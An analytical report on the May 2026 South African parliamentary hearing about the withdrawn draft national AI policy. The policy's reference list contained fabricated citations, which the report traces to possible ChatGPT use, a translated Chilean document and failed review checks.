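# The May 2026 parliamentary hearing on South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

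## The draft policy, the false references and the call to Parliament

On 26 May 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, and senior officials of the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) appeared at an online meeting of a parliamentary committee to explain why the minister had withdrawn the draft national policy on artificial intelligence, whose reference list contained works that do not exist. Malatsi told the committee that internal checks had flagged nothing before the news site News24 exposed the problem, and he conceded a "massive oversight", as Reuters reported in *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). By then the department had suspended two officials and appointed a panel of experts to review the text, and it hoped to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. According to ITWeb, a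 South African technology news site, Members of Parliament (MPs) were dissatisfied because they felt that the department had discussed corrective steps rather than what had happened. The department had not yet finished its own investigation.

### What the draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) takes up 86 pages of the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. It was never in force. The department called it a "work-in-progress" in an explanatory note and said it had kept some of the wording open on purpose so that industry and specialists could help settle the definitions. The draft drew on an August 2024 policy framework, 32 submissions on that framework, and consultations inside government. According to the note, the department planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26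 financial year, which ended on 31 March 2026, ten days before the draft came out.

Much of the text concerned who would govern AI, and the department proposed seven new bodies. A National AI Commission would coordinate policy, and an AI Ethics Board would deal with bias, privacy and fairness. An AI Regulatory Authority would carry out audits and issue certificates. People who objected to an automated decision could take it to an AI Ombudsperson. People harmed by AI could claim from an AI Insurance Superfund when liability was unclear. The fund would be modelled on the Road Accident Fund, the state body that compensates victims of road crashes. The department also proposed a National AI Safety Institute and an "Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre", which would track how efficiently the state delivered its services.

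This structure had critics before the references became news. TechCentral, another technology site, reported on an open letter in which the investor Stafford Masie objected that the government was planning a sprawl of governing bodies before it had committed any money to computing infrastructure. Malatsi nevertheless told the committee in May that, until the exposé, a fair part of the policy's substance "had not been widely contested", as ITWeb's government editor, Mzekandaba (2026), reported in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*. That claim has a thin basis, because the exposé came only about two weeks into a sixty-day comment period.

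The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed, among other things, that every institution deploying AI keep traceable lines of responsibility ending in a named official or entity. It also proposed human oversight of critical AI decisions, especially with generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), and training for public servants who use such tools. The proposals were not binding in April 2026, but they show that the people who wrote the policy knew AI output needs supervision.

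The draft ends with a list of 67 numbered references. Twenty-eight are submissions on the 2024 framework from companies, public bodies and individuals. The other 39 are journal articles, books, reports and web pages. The false references, meaning entries for works that do not exist or never appeared where listed, were among these 39. The body of the draft has 24 footnotes, but none of them contains the false entries that News24 later printed, so those entries do not support any particular sentence of the policy. Some carelessness was visible without looking anything up, such as in entry 27, which runs a Human Rights Watch title and an IT-Online title together under a single number.

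### From Cabinet approval to withdrawal

Cabinet approved the draft for publication on 25 March 2026. The Gazette notice and the government news agency's report, SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), both list a special Cabinet sitting on 1 April alongside that date, but neither gives a reason for the second sitting. The approval allowed the government to ask the public for comment but did not adopt the policy. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the presidency, announced the decision on 2 April, as the law firm Bowmans noted in *South Africa* (2026).

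Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April. The foreword has the same date and bears the name of Omega Shelembe, who was then acting director-general. A director-general is the most senior civil servant in a South African department. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general who answered to Parliament in May, did not sign the foreword. The Gazette published the draft on 10 April, and the public had until 10 June to comment.

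Article One, an organisation that campaigns for public participation in government, asked Malatsi for a longer comment period, arguing that the policy was technical, far-reaching and short on background information. Its director, Tyronne McCrindle, writes in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that days after his first letter he learned that the reference list contained a fictitious journal. He checked the list himself and found six sources that looked fabricated. When the minister's office replied that it could not commit to an extension, he wrote again, described the false sources and called the department's failure to verify them "an indication of negligence". He also asked for copies of the 32 submissions, including those from Microsoft and Huawei, to see how far companies had shaped the policy. MyBroadband, a technology news site, dates the letter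 about the sources to Friday 24 April. The activist Zackie Achmat made part of it public.

News24 published its report the next day. The news site iAfrica reports that Article One's letter prompted the investigation. That may be true, but News24's report does not mention the organisation, and its journalists had by then reviewed the whole list and heard back from three journal editors, which would have been a lot to do in a day. McCrindle does not say who told him about the fictitious journal. It seems clear that Article One had alerted the minister before the story ran. This is compatible with Malatsi's statement to the committee that internal checks had caught nothing, since the letter came from outside the ministry.

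### How News24 established that the references were false

For *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), News24's reporters reviewed all 67 entries. For the academic articles, they looked for the journal and then for the article in it. They also searched for some of the titles elsewhere and wrote to editors. Verifying a reference means checking first that the work exists and then that it supports what it is cited for. The reporters made the first check, and the second did not arise for entries that failed the first.

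News24 printed five examples. The details below follow the list in the Gazette.

| Entry | Title | Supposed authors and place of publication | What News24 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa" | O. Babatunde and P. Mnguni, *AI Policy Journal* 2(3), 2023, pp. 143–156 | No evidence that the journal exists; no such title in any major journal |
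| 9 | "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability" | A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, *South African Journal of Philosophy* 41(2), 2022, pp. 207–217 | The managing editor denied publishing it |
| 10 | "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa" | F. Cavaliere, R. McGregor and M. Hersh, *AI & Society* 37(4), 2022, pp. 565–583 | The editor-in-chief could not locate it; Google Scholar had no trace of it |
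| 33 | "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa: A Focus on Ethical and Legal Challenges" | V. Karr and L. Smith, *Journal of African Law* 67(1), 2023, pp. 95–108 | Absent from that issue and, apparently, from every other journal |
| 56 | "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa" | M. Smith and R. Mahomed, *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* 18(3), 2021, pp. 313–329 | The managing editor confirmed that it does not exist |

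The evidence is stronger for some of the five than for others. Dominic Griffiths, managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, added that nobody named Burman had ever published there. Louise Simpson of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* said that no issue of the journal contained an article with that title or by that pair of authors. Karamjit Gill of *AI & Society* said only that he could not locate the article, so TechCentral slightly overstated his reply when it wrote that all three editors had confirmed that the articles never appeared. There was no editor to ask about the *AI Policy Journal* reference.

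Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three citations for News24 and concluded that they did not exist. He then asked an AI tool about the same three and got the same answer. The tool's answer adds little to his own search, because the affair had cast doubt on the reliability of such tools on bibliographic questions.

Four of the five entries name real journals and give volume and page numbers, so a reader cannot tell from their form that they are false. Looking them up in the journals' own tables of contents would have been enough to expose them.

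News24 could not determine the exact number of false entries and reported "at least six", without identifying the sixth. Six entries are about 9 per cent of the whole list, or 15 per cent excluding the submissions.

The journal checks indicate that the works do not exist, but they cannot alone establish that an AI tool invented them. AI language models are known to produce plausible but false output, called hallucinations, and made-up article titles are a familiar example. Griffiths called the entry for his journal "definitely" a hallucination. News24 was more careful, calling this the most likely explanation.

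Before publishing, News24 asked the department whether it had used an AI tool for the text or the citations, and requested proof that the articles existed. News24 reports no direct answer to either request. The department instead referred to "minor referencing discrepancies", said it was reviewing the list, and maintained that the problem did not affect the draft's substance or integrity.

On Sunday 26 April Malatsi announced that he was withdrawing the policy. Contradicting his department's earlier position, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. According to SAnews, he thought the likeliest cause was that citations produced by an AI tool had gone into the draft and nobody had properly checked them. He promised "consequence management", the South African public-service term for investigating and disciplining those responsible.

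The announcement was a statement on the social media platform X, and the legal paperwork came much later. Ntshavheni reported Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal only on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The formal notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), appeared in the Gazette on 12 June and took effect that day. The April notice was therefore still formally in place when the department appeared before MPs on 26 May, and the original deadline for comments passed before the withdrawal became official. Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* pointed out to organisations wondering what guidance remained that the older framework of August 2024 was unaffected.

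### How the hearing came about

In South Africa's National Assembly, a multiparty portfolio committee oversees each government department. Khusela Sangoni Diko of the African National Congress (ANC) chairs the one for communications and digital technologies. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA). The two rival parties have shared power since 2024 in a coalition called the government of national unity, and they were quarrelling over the draft before Malatsi withdrew it. Diko demanded on X that he scrap the document, and accused him of looking for "a scapegoat (or should we say a scape-bot?)". Dean Macpherson, the DA's minister of public works, called this "the very definition of grandstanding", TechCentral reported. Phumzile van Damme, a former DA shadow minister of communications who left the party in 2021, also wanted the policy withdrawn.

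On 28 April the ANC's study group on communications, made up of the party's MPs in that field, set out its demands in the ANC Parliamentary Caucus' *Statement on Minister Malatsi’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It called on Malatsi to appear before the portfolio committee as soon as possible and account for how the department came to draft and gazette a policy with fabricated references. It asked for a full description of the internal review, including which officials had been responsible for drafting and quality assurance and what discipline would follow. It also wanted the department to commit to a redraft based on real consultation and human expertise.

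The request about the internal review was the most useful of these, because an answer would have shown where the checks failed. The rest of the statement is less careful. Its title attributes the use of AI to the minister, but the text offers no evidence that Malatsi used an AI tool. The study group also wrote that internal investigations had confirmed that AI-generated citations were inserted and passed through several layers of review. Malatsi had confirmed only that the sources were fictitious, and had offered AI use as the most plausible explanation. The group also did not mention, as iAfrica observed, that President Cyril Ramaphosa and the ANC's ministers had approved the draft along with the rest of Cabinet.

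Malatsi wrote to Diko on the same day. In the letter, quoted in Mzekandaba (2026), *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*, he gave the fictitious references as the reason for the withdrawal and told her he had ordered the director-general to conduct a full investigation. He asked for "an audience with the committee once the investigation and corrective plan have been finalised". The department claims that the letter went out before the ANC's statement. The disagreement over timing matters more than who wrote first. The study group wanted him in front of the committee as soon as possible, while Malatsi wanted to come when he had results. The hearing took place four weeks later, which met neither request. The investigation was still going on, so the department could decline to answer some questions on that ground.

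The committee's notice, which the Parliament of South Africa (2026) issued on Diko's behalf on 25 May, described the meeting as a briefing on the circumstances of the withdrawal. It listed three matters on which the department was to account:

- the implications of withdrawing the policy;
- the way forward to a credible and consultative one;
- consequence management.

None of the three items was specifically about how the false references got into the draft or who should have caught them. MPs could raise both questions under consequence management or under the general heading of the briefing, but the department could also cover all three items and disclose very little about causes. Parliament had also scheduled the adoption of old minutes and a briefing on the Electronic Communications Amendment Bill for the same morning meeting.

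According to press accounts, three people spoke for the department. Malatsi led the delegation and took the questions about AI use and about his own part in the oversight. Jordan-Dyani spoke about the investigation and the suspended officials. Jeanette Morwane, the acting deputy director-general, presented the expert panel and the timetable for the new draft.

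## How the false references got into the draft

At the hearing Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, said that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had played a part in editing the policy. She also traced the false references to a document from Chile. These statements suggest different origins. ChatGPT may have invented the references while officials in the department were editing the draft, or the officials may have copied them from the Chilean document.

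### The two statements

Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the two suspended officials had acknowledged the use of ChatGPT during editing, according to *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an account of the hearing by Moonstone, a news service for the South African financial industry. *Suspended officials and fake references*, published by the Johannesburg news site Joburg ETC, quotes her as linking the chatbot to "the editing of the document", without specifying who used it. ITWeb reports that the use of ChatGPT had emerged from internal discussions with the officials.

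The public therefore has only a second-hand account of the admission. None of the three reports quotes the instructions that the officials typed, identifies the version of ChatGPT, or states whether it could search the web. "Editing" might mean correcting grammar, rewriting whole sections or adding sources. A made-up article is much easier to explain if the editing included adding sources.

Malatsi had described the use of AI more broadly. On the day he withdrew the draft, he called unverified AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation. When he tabled the department's budget in May, he told MPs that generative AI "was used irresponsibly during the drafting of this policy", TechCentral reported. At the hearing he spoke of undeclared AI use in formulating the policy, above all in the references. By the minister's account, an AI tool supplied the false entries. Jordan-Dyani distinguished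 the editing, which ChatGPT had helped with, from the references, whose source the department had located separately.

Later in the meeting, she said that source was an "actual document" that someone had shared with the officials, who translated it from Spanish into English and used it as context for the draft. According to Joburg ETC, she called it "the source from which the information emanates". She also said "we're told, that it's from Chile", which suggests that the department was relying on somebody's word about its origin. Neither Moonstone nor Joburg ETC gives the document's title or author, or says who shared it. ITWeb reports the claim to have found the source but does not mention Chile.

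The committee's chairperson, Khusela Sangoni Diko, asked whether the suspended officials had translated a Chilean document containing fictitious references, and whether it had "then found itself in our national AI policy". Jordan-Dyani did not confirm this and said the point was part of the ongoing investigation.

Her reply matters because Diko had only restated, in plainer words, what the director-general seemed to have just said. "Emanates" can mean that the officials copied the entries from the document, or something looser, for example that the document was the material they were working on when the entries appeared. Jordan-Dyani refused to confirm the first reading, so the second remains possible.

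The officials had a reason to read Chilean material. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*, reported on a briefing that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gave the same committee in February, a month before Cabinet approved the draft. Mlindi Mashologu, the deputy director-general responsible for the policy, said at the briefing that the August 2024 framework had used other countries' strategies as benchmarks, and he listed the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda. The department also wrote in the draft that its process had included benchmarking against international best practice.

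This makes a Chilean source plausible but does not prove the account. The strategy that officials consulted for the framework in 2024 may not be the document that someone later shared with the drafters, and a country's published strategy is not an obvious place to find invented journal articles. The draft's reference list contains no Chilean source, so if the document did shape the text, the department did not credit it.

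### How a language model produces a false reference

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again. In training, the model processes an enormous number of references, nearly all of which follow the same pattern of surname, initial, year, title, journal, volume and pages, so it learns the pattern very well. Unless an article is famous, it appears in the training text a few times or not at all, so the model learns little or nothing about it.

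Suppose someone asks such a model for academic sources on AI law in South Africa. It begins with a surname that is likely in that setting, followed by an initial and a recent year. It then assembles a title from phrases common in titles on the subject, such as "legal frameworks" and "balancing innovation". Next it adds a journal name, which is often real because journal names recur thousands of times in the training text. It then adds volume and page numbers because references usually include them. Each step is a reasonable continuation of the one before, but the model never checks that the article exists. A chatbot with access to a search engine can look for the article, but this helps only if it runs the search and sticks to the results.

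Anné Verhoef, a philosopher who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, gave News24 a similar explanation. He said language models anticipate which sources would make a text appear credible and scientific. He also said AI applications are programmed always to provide an answer. That is too strong. Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", although models do not do so reliably.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references that give the wrong authors, title, year or journal for a real paper. It cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Ansari classed 66 per cent of them as total fabrications and found several wrong details in every one of the 100. The sample consisted entirely of false citations,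 so the figures do not measure how often models make such errors. Because a false reference may have a real work behind it, anyone investigating one should look for that work before concluding that there is none.

A language model can also introduce errors into correct references. In News For Wombats' *Re: references* (2026), the philosopher P.D. Magnus explains why the philosophy department at the University at Albany prohibits using a language model even to change the citation style of a bibliography. A reference manager, the software that stores citations, is coded to change the formatting without changing the content. A language model has no such boundary. It writes out the whole list again and may replace a name or title with one that is statistically more common. Magnus gives this as a reason for distrust and does not measure how often it happens. The same reasoning applies when a model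 translates a document or edits a draft with the references attached.

It is less clear whether a model would add references without being asked. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, points out that earlier studies could not answer this because they had all asked the models for citations. The question matters for interpreting the word "editing". Invented articles would be a surprising result if the officials asked ChatGPT only to polish the prose, but a familiar one if they asked it to strengthen the draft with academic sources.

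### Three possible causes

Jordan-Dyani's statements are consistent with at least three explanations, each of which would leave different evidence. The Chilean document may already have contained the false references. It may have contained real ones that the translation garbled. Or ChatGPT may have invented the false references during editing.

| Possible cause | In the Chilean document | In the department's successive drafts | In the false entries themselves |
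|---|---|---|---|
| The document already contained them | The same entries, in the Spanish original | They first appear after the officials received the document | Subjects that suit a Chilean text; details identical to those in the original |
| Translation garbled real references | Real references in the corresponding places | They match the English translation but not the Spanish original | Remnants of a real work, such as its author, year or page numbers |
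| ChatGPT invented them during editing | No trace of them | They are missing before a ChatGPT edit and present after it | Subjects that suit the South African draft; no real work behind them |

The Chilean document and the earlier drafts are not public, so the remaining evidence is the reference entries themselves, especially the five that News24 printed. Entry 9, the article on legal frameworks for AI credited to Burman and Sewpersadh, is a good test because Dominic Griffiths, managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, firmly stated that his journal never published it.

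If the entry was already in the Chilean document, then a text in Spanish cited a South African philosophy journal on South African law. That would be odd in a Chilean government strategy, though a comparative study could do it. This explanation would also leave the article's origin unexplained, because a person or an AI tool must still have invented it before the document reached Pretoria. Griffiths's denial is compatible with this explanation, because he denied only that his journal published the article.

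Garbled translation does not explain the entry well. Translating a title from English into Spanish and back could easily garble it, but surnames and page numbers do not need translating, so a real author should still be recognisable. No Burman had ever published in the journal, so the translation would have had to change the author as well as the title, or substitute the wrong journal. A human translator is unlikely to do either. A language model might, for the reason Magnus gives, but then the translating tool would in effect have invented the reference. Literal translation could more easily explain entry 5, because the name of its untraceable *AI Policy Journal* might be translated from Spanish, but someone would still have to find a Spanish-language journal with an article on regulating AI in South Africa.

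The features of entry 9 are easy to explain if ChatGPT invented it during editing. The title matches the subject of the draft exactly and uses phrases found in dozens of real titles. The journal is real but not an obvious place to publish an article on legal frameworks, and the volume and page numbers look right. The officials' description of what they did is the weak point in this explanation, because ordinary editing does not require new sources.

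The other four printed entries also suggest that the false references were not inherited from a Chilean policy. All five titles contain "Africa" or "South Africa", but a list inherited from a Chilean policy should include some titles about Chile, Latin America or AI policy in general.

### What the reference list adds

The layout of the list in the Gazette provides further evidence. Eleven of its 67 entries have titles in double quotation marks, including all five of the false entries that News24 printed. All eleven are about Africa or South Africa, and none has a web link or a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. Of the 56 entries without quotation marks, 28 are not submissions on the 2024 framework, and 24 of those have a link or a DOI.

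The false references look like a batch that came from one place. Entry 27 supports this, because it runs together a Human Rights Watch title and an IT-Online title. In the full list, the entries for Inayatullah, the Information Regulator and an ISO/IEC technical standard belong between those two alphabetically. The two titles would have been next to each other only in a shorter list without those three entries. Most likely, a separate, ready-made list lost a line break and someone then merged it into the longer one.

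The pattern of quotation marks suggests that the false references entered the draft together, as part of a list, rather than one by one as officials revised the text. It does not show that every entry with quotation marks is false. The eleven include items credited to law firms and news outlets that may well be genuine, and a language model asked for sources can return real and invented ones together. A person could also have compiled the batch from several places and typed it in a single style.

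Three titles in the batch also help date it, because they refer to "South Africa's AI Policy Framework", which the department published in August 2024. If the list came from the Chilean document, that document was probably written in the second half of 2024 or later, by someone following South African policy closely. Such a text might exist, but it would be a strange choice as a foreign model for South Africa.

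Both of Jordan-Dyani's statements would fit if the officials gave ChatGPT the Chilean text, in Spanish or in translation, and asked it to adapt the material to South Africa. ChatGPT might then have turned a Chilean bibliography into a South African one by changing the titles, authors and journals. The references would "emanate" from the Chilean document in a loose sense, although it never contained them, and a reluctance to say that they had been carried over from it would make sense. In that case, the original should cite real works about Chile on a similar range of subjects. This is conjecture, because Jordan-Dyani spoke of translation and editing but did not describe such a step.

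Of the three causes in the table, garbled translation is the least likely. An inherited list is possible only if the Chilean document was largely about South Africa. Invention by a language model explains the entries best, but the entries alone cannot show whether it happened during the editing, during the translation or before the document reached the department.

The department should be able to find out how the false references got into the policy. It told News24 that work on the policy began in 2024 and that the document had gone through many drafts. If it kept the dated drafts, officials can identify the first one that contains the eleven entries and ask who worked on it. They can then compare the entries with the Spanish original and its translation. The officials' ChatGPT history, if it survives, would show their prompts and the responses.

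Jordan-Dyani told the committee in May that the investigation was in its final stages, but a news search in early December 2026 found no published result. In September, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) credited Malatsi with the "clearest account yet" of the affair. The minister's remark in the headline is about the failure to check the references, which the department would have to answer for wherever the references came from.

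## The checks between drafting and Cabinet approval

The false references were still in the draft when the Gazette printed it on 10 April. By then the policy had been through the department, the minister's office, an impact assessment, committees of senior officials and Cabinet. Malatsi admitted to MPs on 26 May that none of these steps had exposed the problem, which means either that someone neglected to check the references or that nobody was assigned to check them. In a statement quoted in TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink*, he said the department "had not picked up that there were issues with the references" before the press reported them.

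### The path to the Gazette

In the draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies described its process as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based" and in line with the government's National Policy Development Framework of 2020. It listed desk research, comparison with other countries, consultations, and a working group on the effects of AI in different sectors. It did not mention any step for checking the sources.

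The draft had passed most of its administrative stages by 24 February, when officials briefed the portfolio committee. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the department had by then obtained a certificate under the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, the government's procedure for weighing a policy's likely costs, benefits and risks. Mzekandaba reported from the briefing that all five director-general clusters had also agreed that the draft should go to Cabinet. In these clusters, the top officials of departments with related work settle their differences before ministers decide.

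Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026) lists the political stages that came next as an economic cluster committee, a Cabinet cluster committee and then Cabinet. TechCentral described the economic cluster body as a council of ministers and expected it to discuss the draft in March. The department had just over a week with the document between Cabinet's second sitting, on 1 April, and publication.

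The table sets out what each stage was for and what the public record shows about the references.

| Stage | Purpose | Was checking references part of the job? | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting unit | Research and write the policy, compile the list | Presumably, but no published rule assigns the task | Officials used ChatGPT in editing; no account describes a check of the entries |
| Director-general | Approve the document on the department's behalf | Not known | No account of what the director-general or the acting director-general reviewed |
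| Minister's office | Give political direction and comment on drafts | Not known | It commented from the first draft on; nobody went through each reference |
| Impact assessment | Weigh costs, benefits and risks | Not known | Certificate obtained by 24 February; no account of how the assessors treated sources |
| Director-general clusters | Reach agreement between departments | Not known | All five agreed by 24 February |
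| Portfolio committee, 24 February | Hear a progress report | No; the committee was not approving the draft | Press accounts mention no question about sources |
| Economic cluster and Cabinet committee | Prepare Cabinet's decision | Not known | Planned for March; no account of the discussions |
| Cabinet | Decide whether to publish for comment | Not known | Approval on 25 March, combined with the sitting of 1 April |
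| Gazette | Publish the text | No | Publication on 10 April, with the false entries |

The only public account of how the references were handled concerns Malatsi's office. For most of the other stages, the record shows that the draft passed but not what the reviewers read.

### The department and the minister's office

The drafters were best placed to check the references, because they had compiled the list and should have known where each entry came from. It is less clear whether anyone was supposed to check their work. In his withdrawal statement, which Fasken reproduced, Malatsi promised consequences for "those responsible for drafting and quality assurance". This implies that quality assurance was a separate task assigned to particular people. At the hearing, however, he said the department had fallen short on "internal processes for AI authentication and verification systems". ITWeb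 reported that he told MPs the department was vulnerable without such systems and could not detect the fictitious references.

Both statements could be true if quality assurance covered things like language and layout but not sources. Which check failed depends on the department's procedure, which it has not published. If the procedure required someone to look up the references, that person did not do it. Otherwise, a conscientious reviewer could have followed the procedure exactly and still passed the draft.

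Malatsi's explanation also makes the task sound more technical than it was. "AI authentication" suggests a system for recognising machine-written text, but reviewers could have checked whether a cited article existed by looking it up. That would expose a faulty reference whether ChatGPT invented it, a person invented it or someone miscopied it. A declaration that the drafters had used AI would have given reviewers a reason to look harder, but they didn't need one to check the references.

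Errors in the reference list suggest that nobody proofread it carefully. Entry 27 runs two titles together, and entry 24 cites a well-known textbook under two of its authors' first names, as "Yoshua, B., & Aaron, C." Entry 37 correctly lists the first as "Bengio, Y." Footnote 23 cites a 2008 article by Sohail Inayatullah on the Futures Triangle, a method for thinking about the future, but the list contains only his 2023 article on the same method, in a different journal. These errors do not prove that any of the works is fictitious. But comparing the footnotes with the list is a routine editorial task, and anyone doing it would have had to read the list.

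Little is known about the director-general's role in checking the draft. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani attended the February briefing and assured MPs that "a lot of work has already been done". Journalists covering the May hearing reported what she said about ChatGPT and the Chilean document, but not what she had read or approved before the draft left the department. They also did not report what Omega Shelembe reviewed before the foreword went out under the acting director-general's name.

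Shaik Imraan Subrathie, an ANC member of the committee, asked whether officials had used AI at any stage and, if so, whether people had supervised it. Malatsi, the minister, replied that there had been no red flags at any stage about undeclared AI use or the referencing. He said drafts sometimes carry a disclaimer that the references are unverified, but nothing in the versions that reached his ministry had indicated this. He conceded an oversight "from my end", saying "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference".

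He returned to the subject in September at GovTech 2026, a government technology conference. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quotes him as saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft on. Whitehead reported the admission "We didn't interrogate the bibliography" in the same month.

These remarks are consistent if the ministry commented closely on the text and ignored the reference list. But not going through "each reference" leaves open the possibility that someone checked a few, while not interrogating the bibliography suggests that nobody checked any. The claim of robust feedback is also awkward for the minister, because it means that his office saw several versions. If they all included the list, the office had several chances to look at it. If the list was added late, its seven pages should have been noticeable.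 In the published accounts, Malatsi has not said which versions contained it.

### Assessors, committees and Cabinet

The impact assessment had more reason to deal with evidence than any other stage outside the department. Anyone weighing the costs and benefits of an AI Insurance Superfund, for example, would want to know what such a fund had cost elsewhere and how often people might claim. The draft contains no such figures. The assessors may have had them in separate papers, or they may have certified the policy without them. Either way, they might not have looked at the reference list at the back of the draft.

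Baker McKenzie took the clearance by assessors and clusters as a sign that the policy had broad support across departments and was ready for public scrutiny. That was a natural inference for an outsider in February, but agreement between departments shows only that none of them objected to the proposals. A health or finance official would read the draft for its effect on health or finance, and could reasonably assume that the communications department had checked its own sources. The Citizen (2026) reported that Malatsi attributed the errors partly to an "overlap in oversight", though he may have said "lapse". Even so, overlapping reviews can fail when every reader assumes that another has done the basic checking.

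Cabinet could have made the same assumption. Ministers had to decide whether the draft was fit to publish for comment, and they would normally rely on the responsible minister for the accuracy of its contents. Publication in the Gazette was even less of a check, because it involves no review of the policy's evidence.

The committee that questioned Malatsi in May had a limited discussion of the policy before Cabinet considered it. The parliamentary programme for the week of that earlier discussion (Parliament of South Africa, 2026) listed a presentation on the "progress" of the AI policy framework, after another on an October 2025 policy colloquium. The published accounts do not show whether MPs had the draft at the meeting. Mzekandaba reports that they raised the timetable, the shortage of skills, where data would be stored, the effect on jobs and how the public would learn about the policy,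 and that they wanted clear accountability mechanisms. Some asked whether the department could finish sooner, and Mlindi Mashologu, who gave the presentation, agreed to try.

It would be unfair to count this as a failed check, because MPs had come to hear a progress report and a question about journal articles would have been odd. The pressure for speed is also a poor explanation. The policy had already passed the impact assessment and the clusters, so the pressure could have affected at most the weeks that followed.

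TechCentral's report on the same briefing names a different presenter, deputy director-general Alfred Mmoto, and identifies Subrathie as chair for the day. Mmoto stressed the danger of AI-generated disinformation and the need for human oversight when government uses AI. Two months later, Subrathie issued the ANC Parliamentary Caucus statement that referred to several layers of departmental review. The department has not yet described those layers.

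The policy's text may have changed after the February briefing. Baker McKenzie reported from that briefing that the policy had five core pillars and that the department had decided against a single AI regulator. The draft in the Gazette, dated March 2026, has six pillars, including one on inclusive growth and job creation that the law firm did not list. It also proposes an AI Regulatory Authority with powers to audit and certify. The officials may have condensed the policy for MPs, and the gazetted draft leaves existing regulators with their own duties. But if the department revised the text in March, the assessors and the clusters approved an earlier version.

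Nobody outside government can be sure which reviewers received the false references. Ignoring the reference list is a different failure from never receiving it. Officials could settle the question by matching the department's dated drafts with the versions sent to each body.

### What the department knew before News24 published

As far as anyone knows, Malatsi's statement is true of the department's own checks. But the department received at least two outside warnings about the problem before News24 published its report. Article One's letter arrived the day before publication, and News24 had also sent questions.

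The one-day difference matters when judging the department's first reply to News24, which played down the errors. It is unclear whether the officials who replied had seen the letter, or whether the minister had read it by then. The difference has little bearing on the history of the checks, because the letter came two weeks after publication in the Gazette and a month after Cabinet's first approval, too late to prevent either.

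The withdrawal followed quickly. In the statement carried by SAnews, Malatsi said that "internal questions", begun after the revelations, had confirmed that the list contained fictitious sources. If those questions began with Article One's letter on the Friday, the department needed no more than a weekend to check the list. The same check before Cabinet approval would then not have significantly delayed a policy that had been in preparation since 2024.

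### "No red flags" in the substance

When he withdrew the draft, Malatsi rejected his department's first defence, that the errors left the substance intact. Part of it returned at the hearing, where he said that the substance had raised no red flags. Set out in full, the defence needs three premises:

1. Reviewers at each stage read the substance of the policy.
2. They found nothing seriously wrong with it.
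3. The substance does not depend on the references, so a fault in the list leaves the policy positions as sound as before.

The text gives some reason to doubt that reviewers read it closely. On page 26 the department proposes an "AI Regulatory Authority", but a few paragraphs later its summary of the new bodies lists an "AI Regulatory Council". The department had said it left some wording open on purpose, but that cannot explain two names for what seems to be the same regulator. The draft also gives the same aim, word for word, for its chapters on digital infrastructure and on research, and a passage on training refers to the "Artificial Institute of South Africa". Reviewers may have noticed these things and let them pass in a draft meant for comment, but the absence of red flags does not show that the text was sound.

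The main dispute is about the third premise. References are supposed to be the evidence for a policy's substance. If a policy rests on a claim about South African law or society, and the article cited for it does not exist, the citation gives the reader no reason to believe the claim. A reviewer cannot make up for this by finding the text plausible, because an invented reference will usually support something that sounds right and so go unnoticed.

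The department has a good reply to this in one respect, since none of the policy's 24 footnotes cites any of the false entries that News24 printed. Deleting those entries would not reduce the support for any sentence in the policy. The footnotes all fall between pages 8 and 21. The first 22 accompany definitions of artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning. Of the other two, one supports the description of the Futures Triangle and the other supports a quotation from the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

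However, the policy has no footnotes from page 22 to the end of the conclusion on page 78, and those pages contain the seven new bodies, the risk rules and all the detailed interventions. On page 20, the department also gives an unsourced projection that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The list at the back is therefore the only published evidence offered for the proposals as a whole, and readers cannot tell which entry is meant to support which proposal.

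At least five of the list's seven journal articles about AI in South Africa or in Africa generally do not exist. Most of its general literature on machine learning can be traced through links and permanent identifiers. A list of this kind can still show that the authors consulted the relevant research, but this one largely fails to do so for South Africa, the subject that matters most. The third premise therefore holds for individual sentences but not for the department's claim to have followed an evidence-based process.

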